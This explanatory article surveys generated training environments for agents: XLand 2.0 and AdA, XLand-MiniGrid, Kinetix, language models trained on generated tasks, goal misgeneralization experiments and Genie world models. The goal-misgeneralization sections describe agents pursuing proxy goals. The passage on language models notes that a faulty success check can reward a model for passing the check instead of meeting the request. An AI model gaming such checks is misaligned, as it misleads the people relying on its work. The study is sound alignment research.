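The generator writes a game by picking a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to get the objects the goal needs. It adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead ends, which are rules that use up something useful and produce something useless. In the probe task Wrong Pair Disappears, for example, the player has to hold a black cube, which doesn't exist until one rule creates it. Another rule destroys the objects needed to make the cube. The player can't see either rule,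 so even a perfect player may have to guess at first.

The 2021 agent could shuffle three cubes around for 50 seconds because it could undo any arrangement. In XLand 2.0, combining the wrong objects can make the goal unreachable for the rest of the attempt, so experimenting helps only if the agent gets another attempt and remembers what went wrong.

The goals became simpler in XLand 2.0. Each is a single relation or its negation, without the "and" and "or" of the first XLand, and the researchers dropped all relations about floors. The published lists of shapes, colours and relations allow only about 500 goals for a single player. DeepMind estimates that XLand 2.0 can produce at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, so nearly all of that variety comes from the rules and the objects.

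### Several attempts at one task

AdA trained in episodes of one to six attempts at the same task. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the simulation returned to its starting layout, except that AdA could face a different direction. AdA's memory carried over from one attempt to the next, but its network weights stayed fixed within an episode, so any improvement between attempts had to come from what it remembered.

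The probe task 3 Spheres Jumbled shows how much memory can help. Only one of three spheres creates the goal object when held, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per attempt. On the first attempt it can only guess, so it succeeds one time in three. On the second, it can repeat a correct guess or choose between the two remaining spheres, which raises its chance to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. By the third attempt, it can always choose the right sphere. A player without memory would succeed one time in three on every attempt.

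AdA's memory was a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which could look back over about 1,800 steps, or six attempts of the maximum length. An agent that used an ordinary recurrent network of the same total size could not adapt. Adding an attention mechanism to the recurrent network recovered most of the Transformer's performance.

The researchers compared two automatic curricula. One was a version of the filter from 2021, with a player that does nothing in place of the random one. The other aimed to choose tasks with high regret. It kept an archive of 1,000 tasks and trained the agent only on these, while regularly testing new tasks and adding any that scored higher than the worst in the archive. A task's score came from the agent's prediction errors on its last attempt:

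|r_t + γ·v_{t+1} − v_t|

Here r_t is the reward, γ the discount factor, and v_t and v_{t+1} the agent's estimates of future reward at steps t and t+1. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn about the task, but they only approximate regret. An agent that fails a task and accurately predicts its failure has an error near zero, even if a better player would have done well. That would weaken the method against a proxy goal that always fails in the same way.

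Both curricula did much better than picking tasks at random. The regret-based one did best, particularly when the agent had many attempts. The researchers used it to train the main agent, a network of 353 million parameters, for 100 billion steps. A smaller teacher guided the first 4 billion steps. Training took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, including a week for the teacher, and AdA was still improving when training stopped.

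### What AdA did with extra attempts

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, with new terrains and games. They gave it up to 13 attempts at each task and scored it by its reward on the last attempt, divided by the reward of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came from the second attempt, but AdA kept improving up to the 13th, although it had never had more than six attempts in training. Beyond 13 it stopped improving, unless the researchers trained it on episodes of up to 24 attempts.

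The researchers describe AdA's early attempts as "structured hypothesis-driven exploration". In Wrong Pair Disappears, it tried different combinations of objects, and after finding the right one it collected the objects more efficiently each time. A simpler policy of trying untested combinations and repeating whatever worked could also produce this behaviour. An appendix result suggests that AdA did not plan its experiments far ahead. Its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight, even though its input included the number of attempts remaining. A player that planned ahead might give up some reward in the first of eight attempts to gather information. The researchers note that such sacrifices may not be worthwhile in XLand 2.0, or that the training may have discouraged them by rewarding every attempt and discounting later rewards.

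For comparison with AdA, 100 people practised on 23 tasks and then played 30 probe tasks. Each player did each probe task once, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts, giving about 19 results for each combination of task and number of attempts. With more attempts, AdA's median score rose about as steeply as the players', or more steeply. "Human timescale" refers to this rate of improvement, not to training, which took 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at normal speed. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast each side improved than of which played better.

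AdA and the players failed on different tasks. The players could solve Spacer Tool, in which two objects must come close together but vanish if the player lifts or touches them, so they have to be pushed with a third object. AdA failed it, with or without fine-tuning on the probe tasks. The researchers note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The 2021 agent, by contrast, learned to lead a follower to a given floor after thirty minutes of fine-tuning. AdA could solve a version of the Small Workstation task that the players could not, probably because that version requires very precise control of objects on a narrow plateau.

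The researchers also gave AdA demonstrations. A fine-tuned agent controlled AdA's body for the first attempt while AdA received its usual observations, and then AdA took over. With any number of attempts, AdA did better than it did without a demonstration, but worse than the demonstrator. Although it had never trained on demonstrations, it could follow them when the solution was a short route or took one or two rules. When the solution took three or more rules, it usually remembered only some of them. Given human demonstrations on six tasks, AdA did better than the human demonstrator on two navigation tasks, but still failed Spacer Tool.

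A second version of AdA trained partly on two-player tasks. Two copies of it did far better together than one copy paired with a partner that moved at random, and in some tasks they divided the work. This looks like progress, because the 2021 agent had failed tasks in which it had to influence another player. But both players in AdA's two-player tasks always had the same goal, so in training AdA never had to work out a goal different from its own.

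### 200 million tasks against 25 billion

The researchers also tested whether a larger pool of tasks makes a better agent. They trained networks of two sizes, with 23 million and 75 million Transformer parameters, for 25 billion steps on each of two pools.

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Tasks (worlds × games) | 200 million | 25 billion |

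Training on the larger pool gave higher test scores, especially for the larger network, and the difference was greatest at the 20th percentile. These results come from one training run per setting, though runs of AdA with different random starting weights varied little.

The agents could not have run out of tasks, even in the smaller pool. They trained on each accepted task for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so in 25 billion steps an agent could have trained on at most 11 million tasks, less than 6% of the smaller pool. With episodes of average length, the figure is closer to 1.3 million. Worlds and games did recur, because each appears in many tasks. Over 1.3 million tasks, an agent would meet each world about 320 times in the smaller pool and about 25 times in the larger one, and each game about 25 times in the smaller pool and two or three times in the larger one. The number of worlds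 and games therefore seems to matter more than the headline figure of 25 billion tasks, which counts combinations that the agent mostly never saw.

The larger pool also added hardly any new goals. If there are about 500 goals, even 50,000 games would include each one about 100 times, so the extra games mostly paired the same goals with new sets of rules. The comparison is therefore good evidence that more varied surroundings help an agent adapt, but it did not test whether a wider range of goals changes what an agent pursues.

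The larger pool had both more worlds and more games, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Another comparison suggests that varied worlds matter. The researchers trained some agents on 250 million tasks, made by combining 50,000 games with 5,000 starting arrangements of a single empty room. These agents did worse as their Transformers grew beyond 42 million parameters. Other agents trained on the same number of games across 4,000 different terrains, and they kept improving with size up to at least 75 million parameters. The two groups had different teachers and took different tests, so the researchers treat the result as only indicative.

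### Stated goal or reward?

In addition to its stated goal, AdA received the reward from the previous step as an input, which the 2021 agent did not. This helps an agent learn within an episode, because it can remember which actions were rewarded. But it also makes it harder to tell what the agent was pursuing.

If AdA's goal is to hold a black cube, a policy that pursues the stated goal would find out how to make the cube and then hold it. Another policy would try things until it received reward, then repeat what it had done. In every training task, the agent received reward exactly when the stated goal was true, so the second policy lost nothing by ignoring the goal once it had found the reward. The starting layout was also the same on every attempt, so this policy could repeat a successful route.

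AdA's first attempts are evidence that it used its stated goal. Before receiving any reward, the agent can learn which of about 500 conditions matters only from the goal, and AdA scored as well on first attempts as an agent trained only for single attempts. AdA is best known for improving over repeated attempts, but this is harder to interpret because most of the improvement would look the same whether it was pursuing the goal or the reward.

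Researchers could separate the two by making the goal and the reward disagree after training.

| Change after training | If AdA pursues the stated goal | If AdA pursues the reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| The reward input stays at zero even when the goal is met | It keeps holding the cube | It drops the cube and tries something else |
| The stated goal names a black cube, but the reward comes from holding a yellow sphere | It goes on making black cubes | It switches to the sphere once it has found the reward |
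| The stated goal and reward both change after a successful attempt | It tries for the new goal at once | It repeats its old route first |

The researchers report no test like these in the main text or the appendices. The closest is a pair of probe tasks with the same layout. The player sees a yellow cube and a black cube from its starting point, but both are out of sight by the time it has to turn right for the yellow one or left for the black one. With few attempts, AdA scored lower when the goal was the yellow cube, and in the published route it went to the black one instead. The researchers suggest that training gave AdA a bias towards black cubes or towards objects on its left. Swapping the cubes' positions would show which of these biases it has.

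In this case, stating the goal was not enough to overcome AdA's habit. AdA may have processed the goal correctly, with the habit taking over only when its memory of the yellow cube's location failed. After a demonstration, AdA went to the yellow cube. The demonstration included both the route and the reward, and the stated goal also named the yellow cube, so the result doesn't show which of the three AdA was following.

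### When nobody tells the agent its goal

*XLand-MiniGrid* removes the ambiguity because its agent isn't told the goal. The environment comes with four sets of one million tasks, two of which also have three-million-task versions. Tasks vary in both goals and rules, with 14 types of goal, 70 kinds of object and up to 18 rules per task. Objects move to new random positions before each attempt, so the agent can't succeed by repeating a route and has to remember which objects to combine.

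The environment's developers trained a recurrent agent, much simpler than AdA, and gave it 25 attempts at each of 4,096 test tasks. Its scores fell far short of the maximum, especially at the 20th percentile. On the most varied set of tasks, they were still well short after a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA took. The developers also trained the agent with all the types of rule but only some of the types of goal. It did much worse on the missing types of goal than on familiar ones, even in the set with the simplest tasks.

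This is a more direct test of new goals than any DeepMind reported for AdA, and the agent did badly. But the result is weak evidence against training on varied tasks, because the agent had neither a Transformer nor an automatic curriculum, and DeepMind found that AdA needed attention and benefited greatly from a curriculum.

The developers also ran a preliminary experiment in which they told an agent its goal and rules. After training on 65,536 tasks, the agent could solve simple new tasks, though inefficiently. Its 20th-percentile score was close to zero, and being told the goal was not enough for it to solve tasks that took several steps.

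### One goal in tens of millions of levels

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is at the other extreme, varying almost everything except the goal. It generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. A level might contain a car, a walking robot or a pinball table, and the agent controls whatever motors and thrusters it has. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue shape without touching a red one. The agent earns 1 point for success and loses 1 for touching red, with a small extra reward for bringing green closer to blue.

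The agent trained for 5 billion steps on random levels, which Matthews and colleagues selected by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. The method therefore drops impossible levels, but it would also drop a solvable level that the agent always fails because of a mistaken assumption. Two regret-based curricula did no better than random levels in preliminary tests, so AdA's benefit from such a curriculum doesn't automatically carry over.

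The researchers kept back 74 hand-designed levels for testing. The agent solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones without further training, but on large levels it improved slowly and unevenly. To test whether it could steer unfamiliar bodies, they placed the blue shape out of reach at the top of the screen and measured whether the agent moved underneath it. It did so reliably with a car and a thruster-driven body, less reliably with a snake, and least reliably with randomly generated bodies. This is evidence that it had learned to steer towards blue, but blue was the target in every training level, so the test can't show whether the agent could pursue a different target.

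One level, Car-Ramp, does separate the goal from the extra reward for getting closer, because the car has to drive away from the target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had not seen the level, reached the target in about 5% of attempts, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. So it had not simply learned to reduce the distance at every moment, at least not always. Matthews and colleagues stress that this is unusual. There were only two levels out of 74 where the general agent's experience led to success and training on the level itself failed.

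### Language models in generated tasks

In 2026, several groups trained language models on generated tasks. These models had already learned a great deal from text, including what most instructions mean, so the results are weaker evidence about whether varied tasks teach an agent to follow goals.

The training method in *Connect the Dots* (2026) resembles AdA's, except that the model solves a series of different tasks in one environment and updates its notes between them. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on series of four tasks in a modified version of the grid game FrozenLake. Its average reward rose from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth. The gap between the two grew from 0.10 to 0.31, so the model had become better at using what it learned from earlier tasks. FrozenLake normally has one objective, reaching a target square without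 falling through the ice, so the tasks probably varied in their surroundings, not their goal.

The goals do vary in *Endless Terminals* (2026), which trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on generated command-line tasks, such as handling files and logs. The researchers kept a task only if o3, a stronger OpenAI model, solved it at least once in 16 attempts. This removed about half of the tasks, including invalid ones, but it would also have removed valid tasks that were too hard for o3. The models did better on every evaluation after this training.

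The models in *Rufus-Air* (2026) also pursued many goals, using software tools in simulated environments. The researchers began with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 environments and kept about 2,000 tasks after filtering, far fewer than in AdA's pool. Even so, this stage of training raised the model's success rate from 35% to 43% on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and from 74% to 84% on the retail part of Tau2, another test.

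Each of these tasks has its own program for checking success, and the result of that check is the model's only reward in training. In XLand, the simulator gives a reward exactly when the stated goal is true, so the reward always matches the goal, but a separately written check can be wrong. If it accepts work that doesn't meet the request, training rewards the model for satisfying the check instead. *Rufus-Air* had to make its checks more robust before training at scale.

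## Which kinds of variety change the goal an agent learns?

Researchers have used much smaller games than XLand to find out what goal an agent has learned. They pick a proxy goal, control how often it fails during training, and then test the agent on levels where the proxy usually fails. The results show how much variety, and what kind, an agent needs to learn the intended goal.

### Moving the coin

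The original CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and they learned to run right. Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random reachable place. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training. They also counted how often it missed a randomly placed coin and carried on to the end of the level.

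Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often, and larger shares helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent the failure, which is somewhat stronger than the original claim.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent running to the end would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed the real coin less often than that, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

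Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory and a pool of almost 100 million levels. With the coin always at the end, their agent also learned to run there. It earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. So the agent learned the same proxy from a pool about a thousand times larger, although the algorithm and the network had changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pool size.

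Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere between a chosen point and the right-hand end of the level, and moved that point in steps of 10% of the level's length. They averaged the results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. When the coin varied only within the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

CoinRun may make this kind of generalization unusually easy. The agent starts at the left, so the coin is always to its right. An agent that runs right and grabs any coin it sees will succeed wherever the coin is, even if it would never turn back for one. Placing a coin behind the agent's starting point would help show whether it had learned this habit or the goal of reaching the coin.

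### Many levels and few distinguishing ones

The number of training levels and the number of distinguishing levels are different quantities, and a pool can have a great deal of one and none of the other. Here are three invented CoinRun pools, each of which supplies a million training episodes at random:

| Pool | Levels | Levels with the coin away from the end | Episodes on those levels |
|---|---|---|---|
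| Large | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1,000 | 20 | About 20,000 |
| Enormous | 100 million | 100 | About 1 |

Reaching the coin earns 10 points. Suppose an agent that always runs right hits a misplaced coin by accident a quarter of the time. In the large pool it averages 10 points, the same as an agent that seeks the coin, so the reward doesn't favor either behavior. In the small pool it averages (980 × 10 + 20 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 9.85 points, 0.15 less than the coin-seeking agent, and training can correct that shortfall. The enormous pool has five times as many distinguishing levels as the small one, but the agent would probably meet only one or two of them, if any.

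When training samples levels at random, the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy matters more than their number. Multiplying one kind of variety by another doesn't raise that share. If a proxy about terrain fails in one world out of 100, it fails in one task out of 100, whether each world is paired with 50,000 games, as in AdA's smaller pool, or 500,000, as in its larger one.

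An agent trained on a small pool of levels can memorize them, including where the coin is in the 20 unusual ones. Training on many levels is therefore useful for teaching an agent to run and jump reliably, and levels that distinguish between possible goals are useful for teaching it where to go.

### Variety that leaves the proxy alone

Whether a level is distinguishing depends on which proxy the agent might learn. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese appeared at random inside a square region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. With larger regions, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

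This seems to conflict with CoinRun, where varying the coin's position over the last fifth of the level was enough. One possible reason is that a mouse could learn to go to the upper right and then look for cheese, which would work in every training maze. Moving the cheese within that region would correct a mouse that goes to one exact square, but not a mouse with this strategy. In CoinRun, the agent passes through the rest of the level on its way to the end, so the equivalent strategy happens to work for coins elsewhere.

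In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not use location as a proxy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding those where the line blocked the way to the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Varying the reward's position in training could not teach the agent whether colour or shape mattered, because the reward was always both yellow and a diagonal line. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, so the preference probably depends on the network and the objects. Whether choosing the gem is a failure depends on what goal the designers intended, which the training levels did not settle either.

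The agent that followed a bot through coloured spheres also trained on varied terrain, but with a bot that was always right. More kinds of terrain would not have given it a reason to be selective about which bots to follow. Shah and colleagues mention a proposal to train it with a wider range of bots so that it learns this.

### Training for the worst case

Most of these agents trained on levels drawn at random from a fixed mix, a method known as domain randomization. It aims for the highest average score on that mix, and as explained earlier, a policy that pursues a proxy can come very close to the best average if distinguishing levels are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train for the lowest worst-case regret instead. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

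G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all possible policies. In this approach, a second program, the adversary, responds to the agent's current policy by choosing the mix of levels Λ on which the agent's average regret is highest. The agent then trains on those levels. The ideal outcome is the policy that solves

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

If a mouse always goes to the corner, an ideal adversary would keep giving it mazes with the cheese elsewhere until it learned to go to the cheese, however rare those mazes were in the original mix.

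Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this ideal also scores within ε of the best possible average on any mix of levels it meets later. The proof has three steps:

1. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that can see the whole level could, in principle, play every level perfectly.
2. A policy within ε of the ideal therefore has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst mix.
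3. The levels the agent meets later form a mix that the adversary could have chosen, so the agent's regret on them is also at most ε.

The proof doesn't assume a particular proxy, so designers don't have to guess which one an agent might learn. Suppose ε is 0.02, 2% of training levels are distinguishing, and every later level is distinguishing with C = 0.9. Training for the average score could produce a policy that loses more than 0.9 points per level, out of a maximum of 1. A policy within ε of the minimax regret ideal loses at most 0.02. The researchers also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best average on every possible mix must be within ε of the minimax regret ideal.

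The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to choose any level the agent might meet later, and it must find the worst mix exactly. If it falls short of the worst mix by some amount, the bound loosens by the same amount. The reward must also be correct on the unusual levels, as it is for XLand's stated goals.

The assumption that the agent sees the whole level fits XLand and AdA badly. AdA often had to discover hidden rules, and in a task like 3 Spheres Jumbled, a player with a single attempt can only guess which of three spheres to pick. Its expected regret is 2/3 however well it plays, because regret compares it with a player that happened to guess right. An adversary could keep choosing such tasks forever. An agent that lost 0.6 points whenever its proxy failed would have no higher worst-case regret, so training would not push it to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues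 extend their theorem to agents with a partial view by adding a term for this unavoidable regret, and they note that refining the objective can address the problem.

Training for the highest worst-case score fails for a different reason. The worst-scoring levels are often impossible, such as mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and no policy can score better on them. When the researchers tried this, in most runs about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those the ordinary generator made with the cheese in the corner. The agents performed badly even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero when no policy could have done better.

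### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three games on a 13-by-13 grid, where each square had a 25% chance of being a wall:

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy is to go there.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish. When the two are apart, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes for the dish first gets nothing.
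- **Keys and Chests.** This is a version of Langosco and colleagues' game, in which the proxy is to collect keys for their own sake. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. Agents that then did badly when tested on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy, as one would expect if they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. The exception was Keys and Chests agents trained only on distinguishing levels, which did worse on the ordinary ones.

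The researchers compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 levels, regularly tests new ones from the training mix, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also edits copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

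Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate was the agent's best score so far on a level minus its current average. For comparison, the researchers also computed the highest possible score with a graph algorithm, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most environments.

| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
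| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Most versions coped with lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with the true best score, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

At a share of 1%, domain randomization would have shown the mouse in Cheese in the Corner nearly 16,000 mazes from the distinguishing generator, assuming that each of its 256 parallel games used one new maze per round of training. The mouse still learned the proxy, though ACCEL with the true best score succeeded in all three games at every share above zero. At the lowest share, about 16 distinguishing levels would have turned up among 1.6 million in the two cheese games, but ACCEL could copy and vary the few it found until they made up much more of the training.

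Regret-based training failed in Keys and Chests when the regret estimate was poor. A mouse that wastes its time on keys rarely gets a high score by luck on a level with only three chests. Its best score on that level stays low, so the estimated regret stays low, and the method passes over a level that could have corrected the agent. This hurt ACCEL more than plain level replay, apparently because ACCEL had more freedom to follow the misleading estimates.

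Each practical method also failed when the share fell too low. Even the better-trained mice did poorly when the cheese was in certain places, which the researchers mapped by moving it around one maze while keeping the walls and starting point fixed. The regret-based methods took about twice as long as domain randomization for the same number of training steps, because they also had to test candidate levels.

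### Why no fixed percentage is enough

The researchers found no share of distinguishing levels that works everywhere. Random coins in 2% of levels greatly improved CoinRun agents, while mice in two of the mazes needed about 10%. The share needed also depends on how easy the proxy is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the network's input normally had six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When the researchers cut this to one copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish's position made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to learn the proxy, but hardly affected those trained with regret-based methods.

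Longer training helped domain randomization a little. When 0.1% of the levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing, it gradually overcame the proxy as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The gain fits the theory, since longer training should reduce ε and so let a smaller share of distinguishing levels matter.

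An agent's own progress can also reveal that it has learned a proxy goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Only once it became skilled did "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" require different behavior. It then cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. In a version where trees could die out permanently, the agent drove them extinct and could not recover.

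### Would a filter for half-solved tasks find the right ones?

XLand's filter kept tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, and Kinetix favoured levels that its agent solved about half the time. Both methods could also select tasks that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, though neither was designed to. An agent that pursues a proxy still solves the ordinary tasks, so the filter gradually discards them. The filter keeps a distinguishing task if the agent sometimes succeeds by accident, because the task then appears half-solved.

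The filter could greatly raise the share of distinguishing tasks late in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator proposes 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are distinguishing. The agent has mastered 98% of the other 9,900 and half-solves the remaining 198, which the filter keeps. If the agent also succeeds by accident often enough on half of the distinguishing tasks, the filter keeps those 50 too, and their share rises from 1% to about 20%. Earlier in training, when the agent has mastered only half of the ordinary tasks, the filter keeps the other 4,950, and the share of distinguishing tasks stays at about 1%.

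If the agent never succeeds on the distinguishing tasks, the filter discards them all. The table shows how different selection rules treat a task on which a proxy-pursuing agent succeeds with probability p. For XLand, I assume the random player earns nothing and a successful attempt earns a reward below the filter's upper limit. For regret, I assume a perfect agent always succeeds.

| Chance of success, p | Kinetix score, p(1 − p) | Chance of passing XLand's early filter | Chance of passing with the stricter example thresholds | Regret, 1 − p |
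|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 40% | Almost 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 89% | Almost 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Almost 100% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | Almost 100% | 35% | 0.1 |

The two XLand columns differ so much because the early filter required one success in ten attempts, while the stricter thresholds required all ten. Even the stricter thresholds would admit a distinguishing task if the agent earned a little reward every time, for example by brushing past the purple sphere on its way to the wrong place, but this is the mildest kind of mistake the agent makes.

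AdA's curriculum chose tasks by the agent's errors in predicting its own reward, so it could select a distinguishing task when the agent first met that task. An agent that expects reward at the corner and finds no cheese there makes a large error. That error shrinks once the agent learns to expect failure, so the task would correct the agent only if the agent succeeded by luck while the task was still in the archive.

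These predictions come from the selection rules, not from experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied how methods that select for learnability, the measure Kinetix uses, affect goal misgeneralization. A direct test would take one of their mazes, keep the share of distinguishing levels at 1%, and replace the regret estimate with XLand's filter.

A selection rule can only choose from the levels the generator produces. When no training level was distinguishing, the regret-based methods in the main maze experiments had no such levels to amplify, and their agents learned the proxy. When the researchers allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, its agents avoided the proxy even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, because the edits could change the feature that had always stayed the same. To get a wider range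 of levels in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators and to learned models that can generate environments.

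## How does a world model generate an environment, and what counts as success in it?

A world model can vary features that nobody wrote into a generator. XLand never produced a pit or a rainstorm because its designers had written no rules for making one. A world model is instead a neural network that has learned from video what usually comes next, and it generates each frame from the previous frames and the player's latest action. But it gives researchers no list of objects and positions that a program could check. XLand's simulator could compute whether a sphere was touching a floor, whereas in a generated world a person or another model has to judge this from the images.

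### How Genie learned to be played

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained Genie, a world model, on 30,000 hours of publicly available video of two-dimensional platform games. The frames were 160 by 90 pixels. The videos did not record which buttons the players pressed, so Genie had to learn what a player could do as well as what a game looks like. It has about 11 billion parameters, divided among three parts.

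1. The **video tokenizer** compresses each frame into codes from a vocabulary of 1,024. Each code covers a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, so a frame becomes about 900 codes.
2. The **latent action model** looks at the frames so far and at the next one, and sums up the change by choosing one of eight codes. A decoder then tries to redraw the next frame from the earlier frames and that single code. Since the code is the decoder's only clue about the future, training pushes it to stand for the most important change that the past didn't already reveal, such as the character jumping.
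3. The **dynamics model** learns to predict the next frame's codes, z, from the earlier frames and the actions, a:

P(z_{t+1} | z_1, …, z_t, a_1, …, a_t)

To play, a person supplies a picture and picks one of the eight actions. The dynamics model predicts the codes for the next frame, the tokenizer turns them into an image, and the new frame joins the history used for the next prediction. The model samples its predictions at random, so the same action from the same picture can lead to different frames. A new player doesn't know what the eight actions do, but Bruce and colleagues found that each kept its meaning from one picture to the next. They compare the experience to learning the buttons on a new controller.

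"Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" tested the inferred actions in CoinRun, the game used in the goal misgeneralization experiments. The action model labelled videos of an expert player with inferred actions, and a new policy learned to copy them. With as few as 200 examples linking the inferred actions to real buttons, this policy did as well as one trained on the expert's true actions.

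They also measured how much the actions affect the picture. From a real clip, they generated one frame using the actions that Genie inferred and another using random actions, and compared both with the true frame x_t:

Δ_t PSNR = PSNR(x_t, x̂_t) − PSNR(x_t, x̂′_t)

PSNR is a standard measure of how closely two images match, in decibels. In a version with 2.5 billion parameters, random actions lowered PSNR by 1.91 at t = 4, which made the squared error about 1.55 times as large. The player's choices therefore affected the generated images, but the test doesn't measure whether the effects were right, for instance whether a platform stays where it was after the player leaves it.

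Researchers with a simulator can record actions instead of inferring them. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes a reconstruction of Genie, including a variant that uses an agent's true actions to remove the uncertainty of inferred ones.

### From 16 frames to a few minutes

Genie had a memory of only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play at the speed of its training video, and it generated about one frame a second. Later models had longer memories and generated frames faster.

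With *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) moved to three dimensions and to ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. Genie 2 is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided here by past frames and the latest action. The published clips came from the full model, and a lighter version ran in real time with lower image quality. According to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025), the resolution reached only 360p.

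Genie 3 generates an environment in real time from a written description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain why this is hard. The history grows with every frame, and if a player returns to a place after a minute, the model has to find the relevant frames from a minute ago, several times a second. Errors also accumulate, because the model builds each frame on frames it generated earlier. Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional map. They describe its consistency as an emergent capability, meaning that it arose in training without a component designed for it. Users can also type an event, such as a change in the weather or a new character, and the running world changes to match.

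The first public version, a prototype described in *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), capped each world at 60 seconds and left out typed events.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the current model on 27 October 2026. The model adds sound, more natural human movement and steering by Google's Gemini models. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible subscribers on 18 November.

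| Model | Starts from | Controls | Speed and resolution | How long the world holds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie, February 2024 | An image | Eight inferred actions | About 1 frame a second, 160 × 90 | Memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2, December 2024 | An image | Keyboard and mouse | Up to 360p | Usually 10 to 20 seconds, at most a minute |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Text | Movement and typed events | 24 frames a second, 720p | Several minutes, with visual memory of up to a minute |
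| Genie 4, October 2026 | Text or an image | Movement and typed changes | Real time, with sound | Up to two minutes in press reports |

Genie 3 and Genie 4 may differ less in duration than the headlines suggest, although the last two rows seem to show a step backwards. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* describes two minutes as double Genie 3's limit, which only makes sense if the comparison is with the 60-second prototype. Google DeepMind promises "a few minutes of continuous interaction" for Genie 4, much as it did for Genie 3.

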